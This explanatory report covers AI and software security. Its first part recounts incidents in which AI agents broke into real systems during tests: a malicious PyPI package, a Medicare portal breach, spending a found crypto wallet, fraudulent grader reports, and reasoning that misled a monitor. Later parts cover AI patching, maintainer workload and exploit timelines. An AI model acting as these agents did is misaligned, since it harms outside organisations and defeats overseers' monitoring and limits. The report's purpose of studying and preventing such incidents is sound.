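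All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in the released versions.

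| Model | Exercise | What the model did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attack a machine, which the model accidentally made unreachable | Took administrator control of an outside organisation's machine | Collected login details, changed settings and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name | Took login details and user records, and deleted an account |
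| Claude Mythos 5 | Hack a fictional company | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software | 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used one security company's login details to enter its live database |
| Internal research model | Attack a machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company | Downloaded files and planted a remote-control program |

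The harm from the Mythos 5 package could have been much worse. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them.

The internal research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company's name, which Anthropic at first took as an encouraging sign. But when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

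Anthropic began its search on 23 July, halted its hacking tests the same day and had identified the first three cases by the next day. It notified Irregular and started contacting the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions, although the earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected in all four cases.

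### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case outside a hacking test involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the scheme. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or login details. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese,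 later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

News of the breach took a long time to reach anyone who could act on it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, at an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily check and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, and in October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament.

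### Other disclosures

OpenAI now publishes a list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. The list had 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most occurred in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent bypassed access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model being tested on 26 June found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment with the money in it. The model called the funds "effectively abandoned" in its written reasoning, and OpenAI discovered the incident in September.

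Some cases on the list are not intrusions. In the latest, from 6 October, a model used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports. The list is therefore a poor measure of how often agents break into systems. A developer that searched its records less thoroughly would also have a shorter list.

Meta and Google have confirmed cases too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Mythos 5 was also involved in the AI Security Institute's August incident, in which agents used permitted internet access to act against real people.

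### Whether the models knew the systems were real

In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had been told they were offline, so it seemed reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now sees two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, meaning they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

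Mythos 5 worried the researchers most. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed, which an exercise would be unlikely to require. Early in its written reasoning, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then decided that the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model assumed they were participants in the exercise.

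To see whether this was an honest mistake, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run, one at a time and without the context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems, while the original model had clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. Part of that gap arose because the researchers asked the copies directly but counted only what the original model had mentioned without being asked. The original model had also been told that it was offline, which was a good reason to expect a simulation.

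The model's behavior in replays is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Researchers replayed the run from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged in 88% of replays that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package as planned. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

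Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but assumed it had agreed to take part. In replays, adding evidence that the business was genuine made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the real site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. An explicit instruction from the operator stopped the activity completely.

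A reminder of the exercise's limits also worked better when it was recent. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule in the opening prompt might have had little influence by the end.

These experiments covered a few runs, and the researchers relied heavily on other models to classify the results. They also tried to read the models' internal states directly and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic considers these signs inconclusive.

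### Impossible tasks and rewards for cheating

Many of the agents looked elsewhere for answers because they were stuck. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the Hugging Face intrusion. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they continued the attack because they had read about a public version of the test and believed that the grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so continuing did not raise their scores.

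Anthropic's models had a similar problem, with no working way to quit their exercises. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented this. When researchers replayed the internal research model's exercise from the point where its target had shut down, and gave it a permitted way to quit, it quit every time. A working exit might therefore have prevented the internal research model's intrusion without any change to the model.

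Training can make this persistence worse. If an automated grader misses cheating and gives full marks, the model learns to cheat more. OpenAI's grader marked some of the answers in the hospital data case correct. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

Anthropic tested this explanation by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that it could pass by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did. The exploits were deliberately easy, so the simulation measured willingness to attack rather than skill.

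Anthropic also admits a mistake in training Mythos 5. It left out some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a job was impossible, partly because it feared these tasks made the model lazy. Staff had found the version trained without them much more usable.

### What the developers changed

Ross McKerchar of Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that these cases are mainly a lesson about containment. Anthropic agrees that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. A routine check should have found the open connection in Anthropic's tests, whereas OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting unknown flaws. When an agent's job requires the internet, as online research usually does, neither a check nor a stronger barrier helps, and much depends on how the model behaves.

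Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets new rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers must verify before each test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the exercise can be solved, and monitor the model as it works. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be false. During Anthropic's own tests, a new monitor blocks escape attempts, ends the run and alerts a person.

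OpenAI has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of that activity. It also isolated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion and delayed some training. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, have published an independent investigation of the intrusion, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

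The Mythos 5 case showed that a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran the record of the incident through a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But removing the reasoning would not always help, since in the internal research model's case the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it had done.

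Newer models take severely harmful actions less often, but still too often to be relied on. In simulated exercises that could not be solved within their limits, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after concluding, correctly, that the situation was fake. It is uncertain how they would behave on the real internet.

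### Who is responsible

Hacking offences commonly require a person who intended to gain access, and in these cases nobody did. Several Australian experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted over the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

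A government review has suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which a company could commit if a model it developed did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop this. Prosecutors would have to examine the company's precautions, but would not have to prove that anyone wanted the intrusion. The meaning of "reasonable" would still be open to argument. A company would seem to have a weak defence if it failed to check whether a hacking test was connected to the internet, and a better one if its agent escaped through an unknown flaw.

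The offence also applies only to the developer, although others may share the blame. Irregular built the exercises from which Claude escaped, and both Irregular and Anthropic missed the open connection. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Australia also plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report security incidents "rapidly". This duty would have applied most clearly to the four weeks between OpenAI recording the Medicare breach internally and sending its email. It is less clear what a company should report when an agent misuses a public service without breaking in. Fortune (2026) reported that for about two months, OpenAI's agents treated a little-used German programming wiki as a message board, where they shared tips on cheating and hacking. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by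 AI agents. OpenAI had regarded this as similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and said in September that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such cases.

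## Repairing software with AI

Repairing a software flaw stops both criminals and runaway AI agents from using it to break in. AI systems can now draft a repair within an hour. People still have to decide whether the flaw is real, whether the patch is correct, and when to release it. In 2026 this work piled up because AI was finding flaws faster than people could assess them.

### From report to release

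Suppose the booking company now receives thirty reports a week, most of them written by AI. Someone has to confirm each one. An agent can follow the report's steps on a test copy and record what happens. A person then decides whether the result is a vulnerability, which can be harder. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that many AI reports to curl involve bizarre combinations of options that no real application is likely to use.

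The next step is to remove duplicates. Several people may run similar models on the same code, and two reports that look different can have the same cause. An agent can compare the reports a project has received, but not those that other finders are still keeping secret. Finders miss duplicates too. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that many of the findings the company had reported to maintainers turned out to duplicate its other findings.

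The company then ranks the remaining findings. Models can suggest a severity, but they tend to overrate it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at Anthropic findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. As with Anthropic's May review, the focus on serious findings probably somewhat exaggerates the overrating.

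AI has changed patch writing more than any other step of repair. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a tool that explains each flaw it finds, gives a confidence level and drafts instructions for a patch. The user can work through these instructions in Claude Code, and the agent can then test the patch, as the booking company's agent did.

A maintainer still has to check that the patch removes the cause of the flaw and doesn't break anything users rely on. They should also look for similar mistakes in nearby code, because outsiders now run AI on every security fix that curl announces to find what the fix missed.

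Releasing the fixes can be a large job in itself, since many users stay on older versions that need their own patches. When curl fixed 24 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 release, Stenberg also updated three older versions, which took 55 separate patches, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* (2026).

Faster patch writing has limited benefit because writing the patch is usually a small part of the work. According to the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the flaw is confirmed. In a hypothetical case where a report takes eight hours to assess, one to fix, and one to review and release, an AI that writes the patch instantly would save only a tenth of the time.

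### How good AI-written patches are

In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, or 80%, in an average of 45 minutes. DARPA announced that teams had patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but 68% is the share they patched of all 63 planted flaws, including those no team found. On its stage slides, DARPA gave the figure as 61% because it counted 70 flaws.

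The systems did less well on the 18 real flaws they found. They produced 11 patches for flaws in Java programs and none for the six flaws in C. Three of the patches came without an input that demonstrated the flaw. The contest scored patches with automatic tests, so the results don't show how many patches a maintainer would have accepted.

Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, reported that open-source projects had adopted 72 security fixes from Google's CodeMender agent in its first six months. Some of those projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. CodeMender checks its patches with tests, fuzzing and a second model that compares the old and new code. Google's researchers also reviewed every patch before submitting it. The announcement doesn't include the number of patches that projects rejected.

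OpenAI's equivalent, Aardvark, tried to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox and attached a patch written by Codex for a person to review. *Introducing Aardvark* (2025) reported that ten of the flaws Aardvark had found had received CVE entries, a count that includes flaws whether or not they were fixed. In June 2026 OpenAI and several partners followed Aardvark with a larger effort, Project Daybreak.

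Anthropic's customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, Techzine reported in May. This went much faster than repairs to open-source software because most companies can approve changes to their own code. By 2 November, open-source maintainers had patched 629 (12%) of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to them, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The 12% includes flaws that maintainers fixed with their own patches, and they had not yet decided what to do about many of the other findings, so it isn't the share of AI-written patches they accepted. None of the three companies' figures gives an acceptance rate.

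In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report much worse results from a stricter test. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities, varying how the models worked (in one attempt, with feedback from a checker, or freely) and how accurate and complete the instructions were. Few patches met the standard for success, which was to block every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Some patches subtly changed the program's behaviour.

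The researchers, who work for the password manager company 1Password, concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to do damage or hide a flaw than to fix it. Their study covered six unusually hard flaws, which is too few to support that conclusion for ordinary repairs, and both AI companies have since released better models. But the failures show why a maintainer can't accept a patch just because it passes its tests. A patch that hides a flaw can be worse than no patch, because everyone stops looking for the flaw.

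### Where the work piles up

Large software companies have responded by releasing far more fixes. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). In May, Anthropic said a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. These companies employ people to assess reports and test patches, whereas many open-source projects depend on a handful of volunteers.

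Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software shows some of the strain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 7,349 entries in the ledger on 2 November.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
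| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Many of the 4,866 reports in the second row were new, so maintainers had not necessarily neglected these flaws. In early September the ledger had only 2,096 entries with this status, which means it gained at least 2,770 in about two months. Disclosure policies often give maintainers 90 days to produce a patch.

Some of the 4,866 may not be flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for every finding, and it warns that these may include false positives. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports (71%), so most had reached someone.

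Others have probably been fixed already. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 findings as patched, almost three times the 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. VulnCheck objected that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, but the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. VulnCheck itself counted 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, which is also far more than the ledger's 217 fixes.

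In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding matches another of Anthropic's own, while flaws that someone else already knew about are listed as "withdrawn". The surge in duplicates therefore doesn't show, as VulnCheck thought, that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. The concern about delay is still reasonable, since Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

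Poireault asked Anthropic for comment but had received no response by publication. The dashboard describes human review as "the rate limiting step". By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. The other 4,147 include duplicates, bugs that maintainers would not bother to fix, and real flaws that Anthropic and its reviewers have not had the capacity to report. Those unreported flaws are better described as neglected than the 4,866 are, because the maintainers may not know that they exist.

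### What the flood did to curl

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. Its team of seven experienced maintainers usually replied within an hour, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Most reports were wrong, and AI had made the wrong ones harder to dismiss. Stenberg's slides analyze one polite, confident report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up.

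Curl used to pay people who found vulnerabilities, which also encouraged people to submit chatbots' guesses. The project stopped the payments on 1 February 2026. Reports kept coming, and their quality improved enormously. By October, Stenberg argued in *ignore the slop* (2026) that "slop" was the wrong word for AI reports because they were usually accurate, though much too wordy. Ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws.

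Accurate reports take longer to handle than nonsense, because a maintainer has to understand a plausible claim before rejecting it. In the week before 24 October, curl received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (2026). That is roughly 20 times the rate a year earlier. If each took four hours, a week's reports would occupy seven people full-time.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg expects this to spread the work over more people and to catch incomplete fixes before release. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, so serious ones stay private. The project considered dismissing low-severity flaws altogether, but a finder could then appeal through the CVE Program and get an entry from someone else. Maintainers label their decisions, which anyone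 can now follow or dispute. Stenberg explains the labels in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026).

In late October, curl also joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the first email, on 5 November, listed 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Claude had rated 44 of the vulnerabilities low in severity and one medium. Many came with a suggested patch, and all had a way to reproduce the problem.

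Of the first 34 reports that curl published, the maintainers had by early November rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and left nine undecided. Fewer than a quarter of the decided reports described a vulnerability. Stenberg did not regret signing up, because he thought somebody else with a capable model would probably have found and reported the same things.

AI-written patches also create work for maintainers. The curl project saw a steep rise in code contributions made with AI, some from people who did not seem to understand what their agent had produced. It then limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

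### Who pays the maintainers

A few curl developers sell support for the software to customers who expect secure releases. Many projects have no such customers. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop work on it in April 2027, and Stenberg doubts that a skilled new team will appear. Without one, curl may have to drop support for the library.

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, according to an article on longform.social. The credits can be used to produce more reports, but not to pay maintainers to read them. The $4 million comes to about $790 for each of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported by November. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would pay for about a day's work, enough for many of the assessments at curl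 but not the harder ones. The organisations receiving the donations also have other expenses.

### Languages that rule out memory errors

Patching removes one flaw at a time, but some changes prevent a whole class of flaws. Programs in C and C++ manage memory themselves, so a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data that the program should not touch. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects ordinary code that might use memory after releasing it. Rust also checks positions in a list as the program runs, and stops the program if a position is past the end. An attacker might still be able to crash the program, but that is much less serious than taking it over.

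Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages without rewriting most of the old code. Vander Stoep and Rebert reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Most of the danger had come from new code, because people had gradually found and fixed flaws in the old code.

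AI has found flaws in decades-old code, which makes rewriting such code in another language more attractive, and AI could also do much of the translation. But a translated program must keep every behaviour that other software depends on, and somebody has to check that it does. It takes less work to have the compiler add safety checks to existing C code. CodeMender has made the changes this requires to parts of libwebp, an image library that had a memory flaw attackers exploited in 2023.

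Neither approach would have caught the missing check on the booking page, because Rust compiles a program with a missing rule without complaint.

### What a formal proof guarantees

Formal verification means proving mathematically that code has a stated property, in a form that a machine can check. A typical property looks like this:

for every input x of at most N bytes, running the program on x causes no memory error

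Tests can't establish that a program handles every input safely. There are 256¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴¹, possible inputs exactly 100 bytes long, and a fuzzer tries only a tiny fraction of them. A proof covers them all because it is derived from the code. For example, if a program rejects any message longer than its storage space before copying it, then no message it copies can overflow that space.

A proof checker, usually a fairly small program, then verifies each step. The checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks, whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI is therefore well suited to writing these proofs, and a reviewer doesn't have to follow them.

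Until recently, formal verification took too much labour to be practical. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. Comparing this work with seL4 slightly overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires, which is a much broader claim than the absence of one kind of error.

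One of the 123 proofs concerns a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. It guarantees that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, however skilled the attacker or the attacker's AI. The proof does not cover longer inputs, programs that do several things at once, applications that use the library differently from the test programs, or errors unrelated to memory. If someone changes the code, the proof has to be checked again and perhaps rewritten.

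Every such proof also depends on the assumptions that the checker is sound, the mathematical description of the programming language matches how the language behaves, and the chip works as designed.

People still have to decide what to prove. The booking company could ask for a proof that its page shows a booking only to the patient who made it. Claude might well supply one, and the checker would accept it, but the receptionist could no longer see anyone's appointments.

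## The race between installing fixes and exploiting them

When a company publishes a patch, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the new version of the program with the old one, even if the announcement leaves out the details. If the software is open source, anyone can read the change in the source code, sometimes before the new version is released.

### What AI changes

A patch reveals that a flaw exists and where to look for it, which attackers don't know when they hunt for a zero-day. Building a working exploit could still take an expert weeks if the flaw was complicated, so attackers left many n-days alone. Models have become good at building exploits for known flaws. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a perfect score on ExploitBench.

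In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attacker whose software watched popular web applications for new patches, identified the likely flaws, wrote exploits and ran them without human input (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Two months earlier, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system on real targets. The attacker seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The software's server also held data from victims and tools for guessing passwords, so it is unclear how many break-ins the automatic exploits achieved.

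Google suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to point models at n-days than at zero-days, because there is less material to search. Exploits built with models can follow disclosure quickly, as they did for two flaws in PaperCut's print management software. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws as zero-days in late August. Within a day of public disclosure, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits of their own. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits that models had helped to write.

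A flaw that defenders find with AI can start the same race. An AI research agent called Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did within seven days, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Greig does not indicate that the attackers used AI, so people may still be able to move this fast without it.

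### Why the figures for time-to-exploit disagree

Published figures for how long attackers take to exploit a flaw range from about a month to less than zero, mostly because they measure different things.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, produces the best-known series. It gives the mean number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack, across all the exploited flaws Mandiant studied. The 2020 figure below comes from *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), and the others come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

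| Year | Mean days from patch to first known attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

The mean can be negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists. Suppose attackers first exploit two flaws 60 and 10 days before their patches, and three others 5, 10 and 20 days after. The mean is (−60 − 10 + 5 + 10 + 20) / 5, or −7 days, although attackers exploited most of the flaws only after the patch. The median is 5 days. If investigators then discovered that the earliest attack had begun 25 days sooner than they thought, the mean would drop to −12 days even though no attacker had become faster.

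A change in the mix of flaws has a similar effect. Zero-days made up 61 to 62% of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's earlier studies and 70% (97 of 138) in 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes that year's steep fall in the mean both to this shift and to attackers exploiting n-days sooner.

The n-days alone are a better guide to how long people have to install a patch. Of the 41 n-days in the 2023 data, attackers exploited 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. In earlier years, at least a quarter of n-days went unexploited for more than six months. The sample is small (12% is five flaws), and the dates are uncertain because victims often don't report when an attack began.

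Most of the fall in Mandiant's mean came before capable coding agents existed. The mean dropped by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had occurred by 2024, the year before Anthropic and OpenAI released their agents. AI may have contributed to the remaining six-day drop, but *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant did not regard breaches even in 2025 as the direct result of AI.

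A website called Zero Day Clock shows a much steeper fall. It measures the time from when a flaw's CVE entry appears, which may be before or after the patch, to the first exploit it can find. Its median was 771 days in 2018 and 84 in 2021, Resilient Cyber reports, and had reached zero by 2023. The median can't fall any lower because the site treats negative times as zero when calculating it. The site's mean was just over a day in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

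A critical blog post, also called *Zero Day Clock* (2026), argues that the trend mostly reflects problems in the data. Its author works on a rival database, Flashpoint's VulnDB, and so has a commercial interest, but the objections are sound. The site defined its measure in two ways, one ending when an exploit becomes available and the other when someone uses it in an attack. Hardly anyone systematically recorded attacks on particular flaws in 2018, so the first recorded attack on an old flaw may have come years after the actual first attack. The site also counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB counted 89.

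For recent years, by contrast, the mean time to exploit is too low because the data include only the flaws that attackers exploited quickly. By December 2026, for example, a flaw published in January 2026 can't have taken 400 days to exploit. The mean for 2026 will rise as attackers exploit more of that year's flaws.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) also measures from the publication of the CVE entry, but it stops when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The measured time therefore includes any delay before CISA learns of the attacks.

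| Source | Count starts | Count stops | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | First known attack | −7 days (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Publication of the CVE entry | First exploit found | Just over a day (2026) |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the CVE entry | Listing by CISA | 28.5 days (2025) |

VulnCheck reports the share of newly exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day the CVE entry appeared. That share rose from 24% in 2024 to almost 30% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. Penligent's *Zero-Day Exploits Are Breaking Vulnerability Management* reports that it fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Half a year is a short period, but by this measure attackers were no faster than in 2024, although AI agents had improved.

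Verizon's announcement of its 2026 report made the strongest claim, that AI had cut defenders' time "from months to mere hours", as quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The PaperCut case shows that an exploit within a day is possible, but not that it is typical, and Verizon's own breach data end in October 2025.

### More flaws, and more attacks on them

The number of n-days attackers use is better evidence that AI has changed the race. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the first eight months of 2026 with 2025. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

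Exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, and n-days from about 2.5 to 7. Google thinks AI tools that analyse patches may be partly responsible, but more disclosures also give attackers more n-days to choose from. A shift towards n-days could push Mandiant's mean back up, since every n-day adds a positive number.

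Zero-days may be catching up. Attackers exploited 22 of them in August, twice the monthly average, although one month could be an exception.

VulnCheck, which counts more broadly, had recorded more than 100,000 flaws for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). CISA had counted about 67,000 CVEs by late September, when experts expected 96,000 for the whole year. VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI and says attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, much the same share as before.

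If the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones. This is only a rough guide to the number of attacks in 2026, because VulnCheck added just 495 flaws to its list of exploited ones in the first half of the year. That list is longer than Google's partly because it also includes older flaws whose exploitation only recently came to light.

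The flaws that AI finds tend to be more serious than others. Google found that 50% of the flaws it identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker remotely run programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. It rated 58% of the probably AI-discovered flaws medium risk and 39% low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% above medium in both groups, so they differ mainly in the balance between low and medium. Google attributes the difference largely to researchers pointing their agents at important software.

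### How long installation takes

The most widely quoted figure for how long organisations take to install fixes is 43 days, from Verizon's 2026 report. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* quotes it as the median time for a flaw to be "fully patched by detection", up from 32 days a year earlier. The figure covers flaws in CISA's catalogue, which organisations should treat as urgent. Verizon's wording leaves unclear whether the count starts when the patch is released or when a scan first detects the flaw.

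*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of only nine days from detection to repair, based on figures from Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with data. Both figures can be right, because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, whereas an organisation has fully patched a flaw only when it has updated the last machine. If a clinic updates nine computers in a week but forgets the tenth for two months, the median repair time is a week or less, but the clinic takes about two months to patch the flaw fully, and an attacker may need only the one unpatched computer.

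Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the cases in Qualys's data were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. Abbasi argues that teams were working as fast as before but had 78% more cases to handle. Qualys sells software for managing this work, and Abbasi uses the figures to argue for more automation. The data cover 2025, so they don't reflect the far larger number of disclosures in 2026.

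A simple formula connects the two sides of the race:

exposure = installation time − time to exploit

Both times start when the patch is released, and a negative result means no exposure. The table uses 43 days for a typical organisation and four days for an unusually fast one.

| Patch installed after | Exploit in use after | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 5 days | 38 days |
| 43 days | 1 day | 42 days |
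| 21.5 days | 1 day | 20.5 days |
| 43 days | −7 days (a zero-day) | 50 days |
| 4 days | 5 days | None |
| 4 days | 1 day | 3 days |

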